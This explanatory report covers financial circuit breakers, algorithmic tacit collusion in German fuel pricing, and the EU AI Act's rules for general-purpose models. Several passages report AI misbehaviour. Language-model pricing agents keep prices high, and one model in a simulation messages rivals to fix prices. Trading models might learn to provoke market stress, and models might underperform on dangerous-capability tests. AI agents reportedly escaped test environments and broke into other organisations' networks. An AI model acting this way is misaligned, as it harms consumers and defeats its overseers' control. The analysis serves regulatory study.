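A circuit breaker could cause the panic it is meant to stop. Suppose a fund needs to raise cash today. Selling now would cost it 1% compared with waiting for a calmer moment, but getting stuck in a halt would cost it 10%. The fund should wait as long as the chance of a halt is below 10%. As the market falls toward the limit that triggers a halt, that chance rises until the fund sells. Its sale pushes the market closer to the limit and gives the next fund a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

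China's experience looks like an example. Its circuit breaker, which took effect in January 2016, halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it reached the second only about two minutes after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. But investors had other reasons to sell, since the currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

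Something similar had happened in the United States on 27 October 1997, when the thresholds there were also close together. The market reopened after a first halt, fell again and hit the second threshold within 24 minutes, which closed it for the day. Regulators then set the thresholds much further apart.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, compared model markets with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, the breaker lowered prices and made them more volatile as the market neared the limit. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020 broadly fitted this pattern. Volatility rose faster and faster near the limit, and sharp downward moves became more likely. Large falls tend to be volatile even without a limit nearby, so the real data alone cannot show how much the breaker added.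 *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that hit their upper price limits during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of those limits grew sixfold when the market index came within 3% of a market-wide halt.

The evidence from March 2020 on whether trading halts pull prices towards their thresholds is disputed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that price falls seemed to accelerate towards the 7% threshold, but research by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group pointed out that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. These near misses count against a strong pull but cannot rule out a weaker one. *A survey on the magnet effect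 of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) called the results of earlier research inconsistent, partly because exchanges' rules differ so much.

The effect probably depends on the design. Investors have more to fear from a limit the market often approaches and from a halt that lasts all day. Hui Chen told Vereckey that regulators should set wider limits in markets that are normally more volatile, and should look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in theory that a trigger based on volatility reduces the pull. The five-second pause of 2010 had some of these advantages. It responded to a chain of orders that the market could not absorb, and it was too short for anyone to lose much by being unable to trade.

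### Which AI systems could have a circuit breaker

A circuit breaker needs a signal that someone can measure quickly, a central point from which to stop the activity, and a pause that does little harm. Few uses of AI meet all these conditions as well as trading does.

| Use of AI | Signal | Who can stop it | Harm from a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated trading | Prices and orders | The exchange | Usually small |
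| AI agents that make purchases | Payments per hour | The payment company | Usually a delay |
| Chatbot that gives personal advice | No reliable measure of bad advice | The provider | Small for most users |
| Sepsis alerts | Number of alerts | The hospital | Missed cases, unless staff take over |
| Downloaded open model | Scattered among its users | Nobody | Depends on the use |

Purchasing agents are the most promising new case for this kind of halt. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, without instructions at each one. If agents normally make 10,000 payments an hour through one company, the company could hold new payments for ten minutes whenever the rate passed 30,000 an hour. It would need a higher limit on the day of a big sale, for the same reason that China needed wider limits than the United States. Halts are poorly suited to pricing programs that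 raise prices over several months, because there is no sudden change to trigger them.

The withdrawal of firms in 2010 suggests that giving every AI agent its own automatic stop does not necessarily make the whole system safe. If one company's agents buy electricity from another's, stopping only the sellers could cause the shortage that the stop was meant to prevent. Someone has to decide which agents must stop together and how they restart.

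### Many firms relying on the same models

In 2010 the large order came from one company, which regulators could identify afterwards. If fifty funds each sold 1,500 E-minis (about $82 million per fund) on the advice of the same AI model, they would sell just as much in total, but none of their orders would look unusual.

Financial authorities have begun to take this possibility seriously. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models or data could take similar positions and react the same way under stress, amplifying a shock. It added that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from major economies, reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked good data on how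 much firms depended on the same suppliers. In December, advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board suggested that authorities strengthen circuit breakers, among other measures.

So far these are warnings, and no authority has shown that a shared AI model caused a crash. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, firms said that only 2% of their uses of AI made fully autonomous decisions. The three most common suppliers accounted for 44% of the outside model providers that firms named. But a supplier's market share is a crude measure of how similarly firms will trade, because two firms can use the same language model for unrelated tasks.

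A better measure would be to give many firms' systems the same imaginary bad news and count how many would sell. In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised financial authorities for their wait-and-see approach and called for AI-specific stress tests. These tests should also cover the sudden loss of a widely used model. If an outage forced many firms to stop trading at once while their customers kept selling, buyers would disappear much as they did at 2:45 p.m. on 6 May 2010.

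## Fuel-pricing algorithms in Germany: harm without an agreement

Circuit breakers stop sudden price movements, but interacting programs can also do harm slowly. In small German markets where every petrol station appears to have adopted pricing software, profit margins rose by roughly a third, and nobody has found direct evidence that the owners agreed to raise them. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to respond to a price cut with one of their own.

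### Finding out who used the software

Since 2013, German fuel stations have had to report every price change in real time to a unit of the Federal Cartel Office, which passes the prices on to apps for drivers. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that bought it, so they inferred adoption from the prices.

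Two of the researchers describe the method in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). The team looked for abrupt changes in how often a station altered its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as having adopted an algorithm if its sharpest breaks in at least two of these four measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

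Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profits. An ambitious manager, for example, might buy the software and raise margins by other means. The researchers therefore used only the part of adoption they could predict from a station's brand, since brand headquarters often help to pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average.

The average combines markets with very different results. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor, or in markets of two or three stations where only some adopted pricing algorithms. In markets of that size, margins rose only where every station adopted, by almost 40% according to Clark and Ershov, or by 30% according to a talk Ershov gave for the Marketing Science Institute (MSI, 2024). In a 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues, the increase in two-station markets was 3.2 cents a litre,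 or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank, and it began only about a year after both stations had adopted.

This pattern is more informative than the exact percentage, because software that only forecast demand better should have helped a lone station too. Where all stations had adopted the software, they also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

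### How programs learn to keep prices high

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and co-authors showed in simulations that simple learning programs can develop such behaviour by themselves. Each of two programs set a price in every period, based only on past prices and its own profit. Neither program started with any information about the market, could communicate with the other, or was instructed to cooperate.

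The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each one kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the two prices of the previous period. After each period it revised one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight it gives to the next period's profit compared with this one's. The program usually charged the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tried one at random, and did so less often over time.

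Suppose program A tries a low price. B loses customers and gradually learns that it earns more by cutting its own price when A has just cut. A's table then begins to record that a cut brings one good period followed by several poor ones, so A earns more by leaving its price high.

In Calvano's main experiments, profits settled 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out what kept profits that high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next few periods both prices rose to roughly their earlier levels.

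### When undercutting does not pay

In a hypothetical village with two petrol stations, each station earns €600 a day if both charge a high price and €200 if both charge a low price. A station that undercuts the other earns €1,000 that day, while its rival earns nothing.

Anyone who cared only about today would undercut. But suppose the rival then charges the low price every day from tomorrow. Undercutting gains €400 once and loses €400 on each later day, so the high price holds if

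400 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) ≥ 400

The sum in brackets equals δ/(1 − δ), which reaches 1 when δ is 0.5. Each program must therefore count a euro earned tomorrow as worth at least 50 cents today. If the punishment lasts only five days, δ must be at least 0.51, and if it lasts two days, at least 0.62. Calvano's programs had a δ of 0.95 in most experiments, so even a short punishment was enough.

Fast pricing software makes the high price easier to sustain. If the rival notices the cut after a tenth of the day instead of overnight, the undercutter gains €40 and then loses €360 over the rest of the day, so even a station that cared only about that day's profit would keep its price high.

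### Language models as price setters

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) repeated the exercise with a language model, GPT-4. In each of 300 rounds, two copies of the model set new prices after receiving the history of prices and profits and their own earlier notes. The instructions told them to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but prices still rose above the competitive level. Prices were lower, but still above that level, when the prompt reminded the model that a lower price usually sells more. With the prompt that led to the highest prices, the models more often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war.

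Ryan Lin and co-authors (2024) had language models sell several products, and the models tended to divide the market, each concentrating on a different product. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending machine business with instructions to maximise its balance, wrote to its competitors and got them to agree on prices. A cartel lawyer would readily recognise those messages as price-fixing, whereas the copies of GPT-4 in the earlier experiment had not communicated with each other at all.

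### No agreement to find

European competition law prohibits agreements and concerted practices between companies, and the main American statute prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Watching a competitor's public prices and adjusting to them is generally legal. Clark and Ershov conclude that a company that independently adopts pricing software breaks no competition law in most jurisdictions. Authorities concentrate on communication between companies because a high price might reflect high costs and seldom proves collusion by itself.

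Inspecting one program may not reveal the harm. Software might, for example, charge €1.80 a litre and immediately match any lower price nearby. If the station next door charges €1.70, the software also charges €1.70 and looks competitive. If the station next door runs the same software, both stay at €1.80 indefinitely, because neither ever has a lower price to match. The code is the same in both cases, so the damage depends on what the other programs do, as it did with the selling program in the 2010 flash crash.

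Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities run pricing programs through simulated scenarios and flag those that punish price cuts. This is feasible for Calvano's programs, whose tables had only 3,375 entries each. But ordinary competitive businesses also match a competitor's price cuts, so banning that response could stop prices from falling. A better test would pair each program with copies of itself and with its actual local rivals, then measure the resulting price. The result would hold only for those pairings, and only until the programs learned something new.

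Fault is hard to assign. The station owner asked for more profit, the vendor sold a lawful product, and the state published the prices that the software uses. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of harm emerged, companies could be required to prove that their algorithm had not contributed to an infringement. It also suggested that liability could extend to the firms supplying the expertise. Both ideas presuppose an infringement. EU incident reporting has a related gap because it starts from a single system.

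Prices can rise even without punishment. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that simple rules that react to rivals' prices can raise overall prices even when every firm is competing as hard as it can. A slow seller has less to gain from cutting its price if it knows that a faster one will always respond. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) concludes that antitrust law cannot solve the problem and proposes rules on when and how firms may set prices.

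### How far to trust the evidence

The researchers inferred which German stations had adopted pricing algorithms, and the size of the estimated effect depends on how they did this. The 2021 draft used three measures, classed about 30% of stations as adopters and estimated that margins rose by 9% on average. The later version used four measures and found fewer adopters and a larger effect. Both versions found the difference between markets, which is a good reason to give that finding more weight than any single percentage.

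The results also count against the explanation that margins rose because brands changed their pricing policy when they introduced the software. Shell, for instance, had begun a price-matching scheme in 2015. A new policy at one brand should have raised margins even where only that brand's station adopted the software, and the study found no change there. Towns where every station adopted may still have differed from other towns in ways the data do not capture. Customer lists from the software vendors would settle much of this, and Clark and Ershov ask authorities to collect them in a census.

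*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) found that only a handful of Swedish stations use AI and that their margins are somewhat lower on average. This does not necessarily contradict the German evidence. With so few adopters, most of them presumably compete with stations that don't use AI, and German adopters in that position did not see higher margins either.

Another objection to the simulations is that their programs learn far too slowly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that German stations changed prices about once an hour, while Calvano's programs needed around a million steps. At that pace, learning would have taken 114 years, but margins in Germany began to rise after one. So the stations did not start with an untrained version of Calvano's program. However, vendors can train software on past data before they sell it, and the language models reached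 high prices within 300 rounds. The 2026 paper replaces Q-learning with a more modern method to address the slow learning.

High prices also depend on the number of sellers and the design of the programs. In Calvano's simulations, the profit gain fell from 85% of the possible maximum with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices came much closer to the competitive level when programs also worked out what they would have earned at other prices. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argue that some apparent collusion is a mistake by programs that stop experimenting too early. Drivers pay the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause, because better software should correct a mistake, whereas it might make a punishment strategy more reliable.

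### One price rise a day

A government can change the conditions in which pricing programs interact without examining any of them. Since 2011 Austria has let fuel stations lower prices at any time but raise them only once a day, at noon. Germany adopted the same limit on 1 April 2026, after the Iran war pushed up fuel prices. The aim was to make prices more transparent and reduce short-term spikes, and pricing software was not the main target.

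*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026), the first measurement of the change's effect, compared about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after it. Margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, more than the 3.2 cents that the 2021 draft attributed to software in two-station markets. The paper found no significant effect on diesel, but that estimate is so imprecise that a rise of 5 cents would also fit the data.

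Because the rule took effect everywhere on the same day, Jung and colleagues had no unaffected German stations for comparison. They assume that margins would otherwise have followed their earlier trend, which is a bold assumption during an oil crisis. The effect also faded over the two weeks. According to AFP's *Kartellamt* (2026), Andreas Mundt, head of the cartel office, objected that the study measured prices but not how much people bought at each price.

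Mundt's point could matter a good deal. Suppose petrol used to cost €2.00 all day and now costs €1.97 for half the day and €2.13 for the other half. The average price over the day has risen by 5 cents, but drivers as a group pay less if they buy more than 81% of their fuel in the cheap half. That would be a large shift, and some people can't choose when they refuel. Drivers could also save before the reform by waiting for a dip, although the dips were harder to predict.

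The rule could plausibly raise margins because a station that cuts its price at two in the afternoon cannot raise it again until noon the next day, so it has more to lose by starting a price war. A rival can still match the cut within minutes, because the rule does not limit reductions. In the village example, the rival could still punish the first cut, and the station that made it would stand to lose more. The economist Justus Haucap, one of Jung's co-authors, made a similar point to the German parliament and suggested moving the permitted increase to the evening.

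The evidence from Austria is inconclusive. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Becker and co-authors as finding lower prices, especially for petrol, while Jung and colleagues cite Becker's work as showing no clear effect on average prices. Austria also has a second rule, which Germany did not adopt, that its official price comparison shows drivers only the cheaper half of stations, so a station has to undercut others to appear. Haucap told parliament that the evidence shows this increases competition.

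The noon rule has at least made prices change less often during the day. The Bundeskartellamt's *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026) reports just under eight changes a day on average, compared with up to 50 at some stations before. Prices jump by about 7.3% at noon, then fall, reversing nearly 80% of that increase by six in the evening.

Authorities can check compliance from a list of timestamped prices alone, but they were slow to enforce the rule. AFP reported that about one station in four broke it at least once in April, when most German states had not yet named an authority to punish violations. Lower Saxony later issued about 1,900 warnings of €55 each, according to Mittelrhein-Tageblatt's *Tankstellen unter Verdacht* (2026), although the law allows fines of up to €100,000. The cartel office now detects suspected violations automatically and forwards them to the states.

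The government wants to go further and cap fuel prices from January 2027, as Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Nach Verhandlungen in der Koalition* reports, but parliament has not yet approved the plan. In Bundeskartellamt's *Quartalsbericht der Markttransparenzstelle für Kraftstoffe veröffentlicht* (2026), Mundt warned that if the cap was too high, sellers might align their prices with it instead of undercutting each other. Learning programs could arrive at the same result without instructions to do so.

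### Acting on a market without an offence

Competition authorities in some countries can order changes to a market even if nobody has broken the law. Britain used such a power to make the airport operator BAA sell Gatwick and Stansted. Germany created a similar power in November 2023. If the cartel office finds a significant and continuing disruption of competition after a sector inquiry, it can order companies to change how they deal with customers or share data. As a last resort, it can order them to sell parts of their business.

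This fits tacit collusion better than cartel law does, because the office has to show that competition is not working but does not have to prove an agreement. It still has to choose a remedy. Delaying competitors' access to live prices would make them slower to punish a price cut, but drivers use the same data to find cheap fuel. Fernando Luco found that price disclosure raised petrol margins in Chile, while Felix Montag and Christoph Winter found that it lowered them in Germany.

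The 2026 fuel legislation strengthened the cartel office's powers over refineries and wholesalers. Steptoe's *Fuel Prices and Competition Law* explains that the office can start from a conspicuous gap between prices and costs, which the company must then justify. A similar rule for petrol stations would let an authority act on high margins without explaining how the software produced them. Someone would also have to decide what margin is reasonable, and a station in a remote village needs a larger one than a station beside a supermarket. Progress at the wholesale level has been slow so far. A court in Düsseldorf confirmed that two refineries must supply information, but the office has not promised quick results, according to ntv's *Kartellamt meldet erste Erfolge bei Spritpreis-Ermittlungen* (2026).

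### Banning shared tools and pooled data

If competitors all use one vendor's software, the vendor can coordinate their prices without the competitors ever speaking to each other. American landlords and the software company RealPage have faced many lawsuits on this theory. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) cites Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim's finding that a common algorithm in rental housing set rents as if it took competitors' profits into account.

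Since December 2025, New York has prohibited landlords from setting rents with software that performs this coordinating function, whether the data it uses are public or private. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers all industries but only prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes such cases easier to bring.

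RealPage and the US Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025 that restricts the data instead. RealPage could train its models on other landlords' private data only if the data were at least 12 months old, and could not use such data at all when calculating a recommendation. A monitor would check compliance. A practical advantage of data rules is that an inspector can verify which data enter a program without understanding what the program does with them. There is not yet good evidence of how the settlement or the state laws have affected rents.

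None of these measures would clearly apply to the German petrol stations. Harrington (2024) writes that many of them adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, but Assad and colleagues could not observe which product each station used. If neighbouring stations shared a vendor, a rule like New York's might apply to them. If they used separate programs that learned from public prices, there would be no shared tool to ban and no private data to withhold.

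Public data can also strengthen the effect of a shared vendor. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* examined companies that sell power from large batteries and outsource their bidding to software providers. Bids from the same provider moved together more closely than bids from different providers, and the gap widened after a reform in July 2025 gave everyone better information about the market.

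## The EU AI Act: writing rules for models that keep changing

Unlike Germany's limit on fuel price increases, which applies whatever software a station uses, the European Union's AI Act regulates the AI itself. The Act entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages, so companies may replace their models several times before a given duty takes effect. Lawmakers therefore gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, several ways to adjust the rules without a new law.

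### Rules for uses and rules for models

One half of the Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and arrange human oversight. Chatbot providers have the lighter duty of telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The Act places no obligations on the remaining systems, which the Commission estimated at 85% of the total when it prepared its proposal.

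Sorting by use suits a product with one purpose. But the same language model can write a poem, answer a bank's customers and rank job applicants, and these uses belong to three different risk levels. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations.

Under these rules, every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

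### What counts as systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the companies and products that build on the models.

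Financial regulators use "systemic" for risks that come from the connections between firms, while the AI Act uses it only for risks that come from the abilities of advanced models. Even large losses to drivers would not count as a systemic risk under the Act if they came from a thousand simple pricing programs that together pushed up the price of petrol.

*Article 51* of the Act puts a model in the systemic-risk class if technical assessment shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities when a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that threshold, or after learning that it will, and can present evidence that the model poses no systemic risk.

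### The code of practice

Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the clause that lets providers of systemic-risk models rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until an official European standard exists. A provider that rejects the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused.

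A provider that follows the code's safety chapter first writes a framework for assessing and limiting systemic risks. Before releasing a model, it tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for other systemic risks, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It normally has to bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it cannot find anyone qualified.

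Companies must also decide who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the process functions. The people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Under the code, each provider defines its own levels of risk and explains why it considers a given level acceptable. The AI Office can object to a weak framework, but the code sets no maximum tolerable risk, so the office has no fixed requirement to apply, such as the rule that a lift brake must hold a fully loaded car. This makes the code adaptable, since a provider can add a danger to its framework as soon as researchers discover it. But two companies could also follow the code and reach different decisions about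 equally dangerous models.

### Working out the threshold for one model

The Commission's formula for training compute, 6 × P × D (parameters and training tokens), shows where a real model stands. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and that it trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

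Training the model therefore took nearly four times the threshold amount of compute, and it crossed the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through. The smaller 70-billion-parameter version was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. This is below the threshold, so the presumption does not apply to it.

In December 2024, Meta released Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model with similar training compute. Meta said that it performed about as well as the 405-billion-parameter model on text tasks. It scored 77% on one set of competition mathematics problems, while the larger model scored 74%. Meta attributed this to improvements in the later stages of training. A company could now get similar abilities from a model below the threshold, only five months after the larger model appeared.

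### Three ways around the number

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. The fine-tuned model solved 73% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition. The same Alibaba model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

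Alibaba had trained its model on about 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,000 tokens and it used each one twice, the fine-tuning added 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, or about 0.04%. Under a recital of the Act, one of the explanatory passages before its articles, the compute used to generate training data also counts, but generating these examples would have taken even less than the fine-tuning. The 6 × P × D estimate for the small model leaves out R1's own training, which made the examples valuable.

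Better algorithms have a similar effect across the whole industry. Anson Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in December 2023 using about 4 × 10²³ operations, a reduction by a factor of 23. The estimate is rough, and their range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time implies a reduction by a factor of between 6 and 150.

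A developer can also apply more compute when people use the model. Kolt and colleagues point out that reasoning models gained new abilities this way, by working through a problem at length before answering. Suppose a model finds a way into a computer network in 5% of attempts. If it makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If the model has 70 billion parameters and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, the 50 attempts take about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly a hundred-millionth of its training compute. None of this compute counts towards the threshold. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise, as it is when a password works.

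The threshold can miss some dangerous models, and it can also include models that are no longer among the most advanced. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, but the threshold is fixed at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. As the largest training runs grow, models just above the threshold fall further behind the leading ones, and their providers have a stronger case for an exemption.

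### Why keep such a crude measure

Developers have to reserve chips and plan a large training run well in advance, so they can estimate its compute before it starts. They can't test the model's abilities until it is at least partly trained. The compute estimate lets the AI Office ask what safeguards a company has prepared while the company can still change its plans.

Compute is also easy to calculate and hard to conceal completely, because large runs leave records of chips, electricity and cloud bills. Tests of dangerous abilities require specialists and time, and a model might underperform on them. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should therefore use compute as an initial filter to decide which models deserve closer attention, but not as the only basis for choosing a model's safeguards. That year, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship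 between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast for thresholds to work.

Hooker's objection is strongest against a law that relies on a compute threshold alone. The AI Act's threshold is closer to Heim and Koessler's filter. In a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, training compute is "one of the relevant approximations" of what a model can do, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in such a designation. The practical weakness is that the Commission first has to notice the smaller model, and nobody has to notify it merely because distillation has made such a model unusually capable.

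The presumption is more useful for a first release than for later changes. Under the separate one-third rule, most fine-tuning by other companies does not trigger the provider duties. A reasonable reform would keep the 10²⁵ compute threshold as an early warning and add short capability tests for widely used models below it.

### How the Act is supposed to keep up

The Act has four main ways to adapt. Through delegated acts, the Commission can change specified parts of the law, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block the changes. European standards bodies write harmonised standards, which turn general duties into technical requirements, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. Codes of practice serve a similar purpose for general-purpose models until standards exist. Guidelines explain how the Commission interprets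 the Act but do not bind the courts.

| Means | What it can adapt | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated acts | The compute threshold and the list of high-risk uses | The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the July 2026 text |
| Standards | Technical requirements for high-risk systems | Late, which led lawmakers to postpone the duties |
| Code of practice | How providers of general-purpose models comply | Published in July 2025, about two months late |
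| Guidelines | How the Commission interprets the Act | Model guidelines adopted in July 2025; high-risk draft published in May 2026, over three months late |

DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission adopted the guidelines on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began to apply on 2 August. Broad definitions have also reduced the need to rewrite the Act. It has no category for AI agents, but the Commission considers that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them.

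Standards have been the weakest part of the Act. In the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, the European Union (2026) blamed late standards and slow preparations by national authorities for a heavier compliance burden than expected. The delay in standards is partly another sign of the missing specification, since experts have to agree on how to measure properties such as robustness before they can set a required level.

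### Postponing the high-risk duties

In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the high-risk duties only after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available. If that took too long, the duties would start anyway, 16 months late for sensitive uses such as hiring and 12 months late for AI in regulated products. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. They adopted the change in July 2026 as part of a package called the digital omnibus.

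Duties for sensitive uses now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. These are the latest dates the Commission's proposal would have allowed. Fixing the dates gives companies certainty, but it also means the public won't be protected earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

Kolt and colleagues criticized the Act for not specifying what information would lead officials to revise it. The Commission's omnibus proposal did specify a trigger, the availability of standards, but lawmakers replaced it with fixed dates. The omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to adoption, which showed that the Act is easier to amend than Kolt and colleagues had expected. It mostly relaxed or delayed duties, though it also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

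The transition rules could give companies a reason to delay large improvements to their AI systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the duties apply to high-risk systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the new dates. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could avoid the duties by not changing the design significantly, even if a change would make the tool fairer.

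### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, gain access to models for testing, order corrections and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

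The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of questions. One group covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance.

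In October the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* (Bloomberg) reports that formal proceedings could follow in December or January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has not opened formal proceedings against either company or fined them.

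In September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier threatened stronger measures, saying the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Capacity may be a constraint. The AI Office has 40 officials working on AI safety, out of 140 staff (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), though a panel of 60 independent experts also advises it.

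The legal dispute will probably depend on whether the Act covers a model during testing, since it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to a Commission official, the rules do not apply in the test phase but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, the duties would begin only after containment had failed, too late to require good containment. Article 55 is a better basis for that requirement, because it requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from release and use. No court has decided between these interpretations.

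### Risks that nobody foresaw

Kolt and colleagues object to the words "reasonably foreseeable" because connected systems pose unpredictable, cascading risks. Read narrowly, the definition would excuse a provider whose model caused a disaster no one had imagined. The wording about risks that spread to other companies and products does cover cascades from a model to everything built on it. It fits less well when several providers' models cause damage by reacting to one another.

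The code partly fills that gap. It requires providers to look beyond the four named dangers, and lists collusion, conflict and poor coordination with other AI systems among the tendencies they should consider. Providers must also update their assessments when they have reason to think the risks have changed. But they assess their own models, and none can easily test how its model will behave alongside competitors' unreleased ones. The AI Office has the power to gain access to models, and could use it to arrange joint tests.

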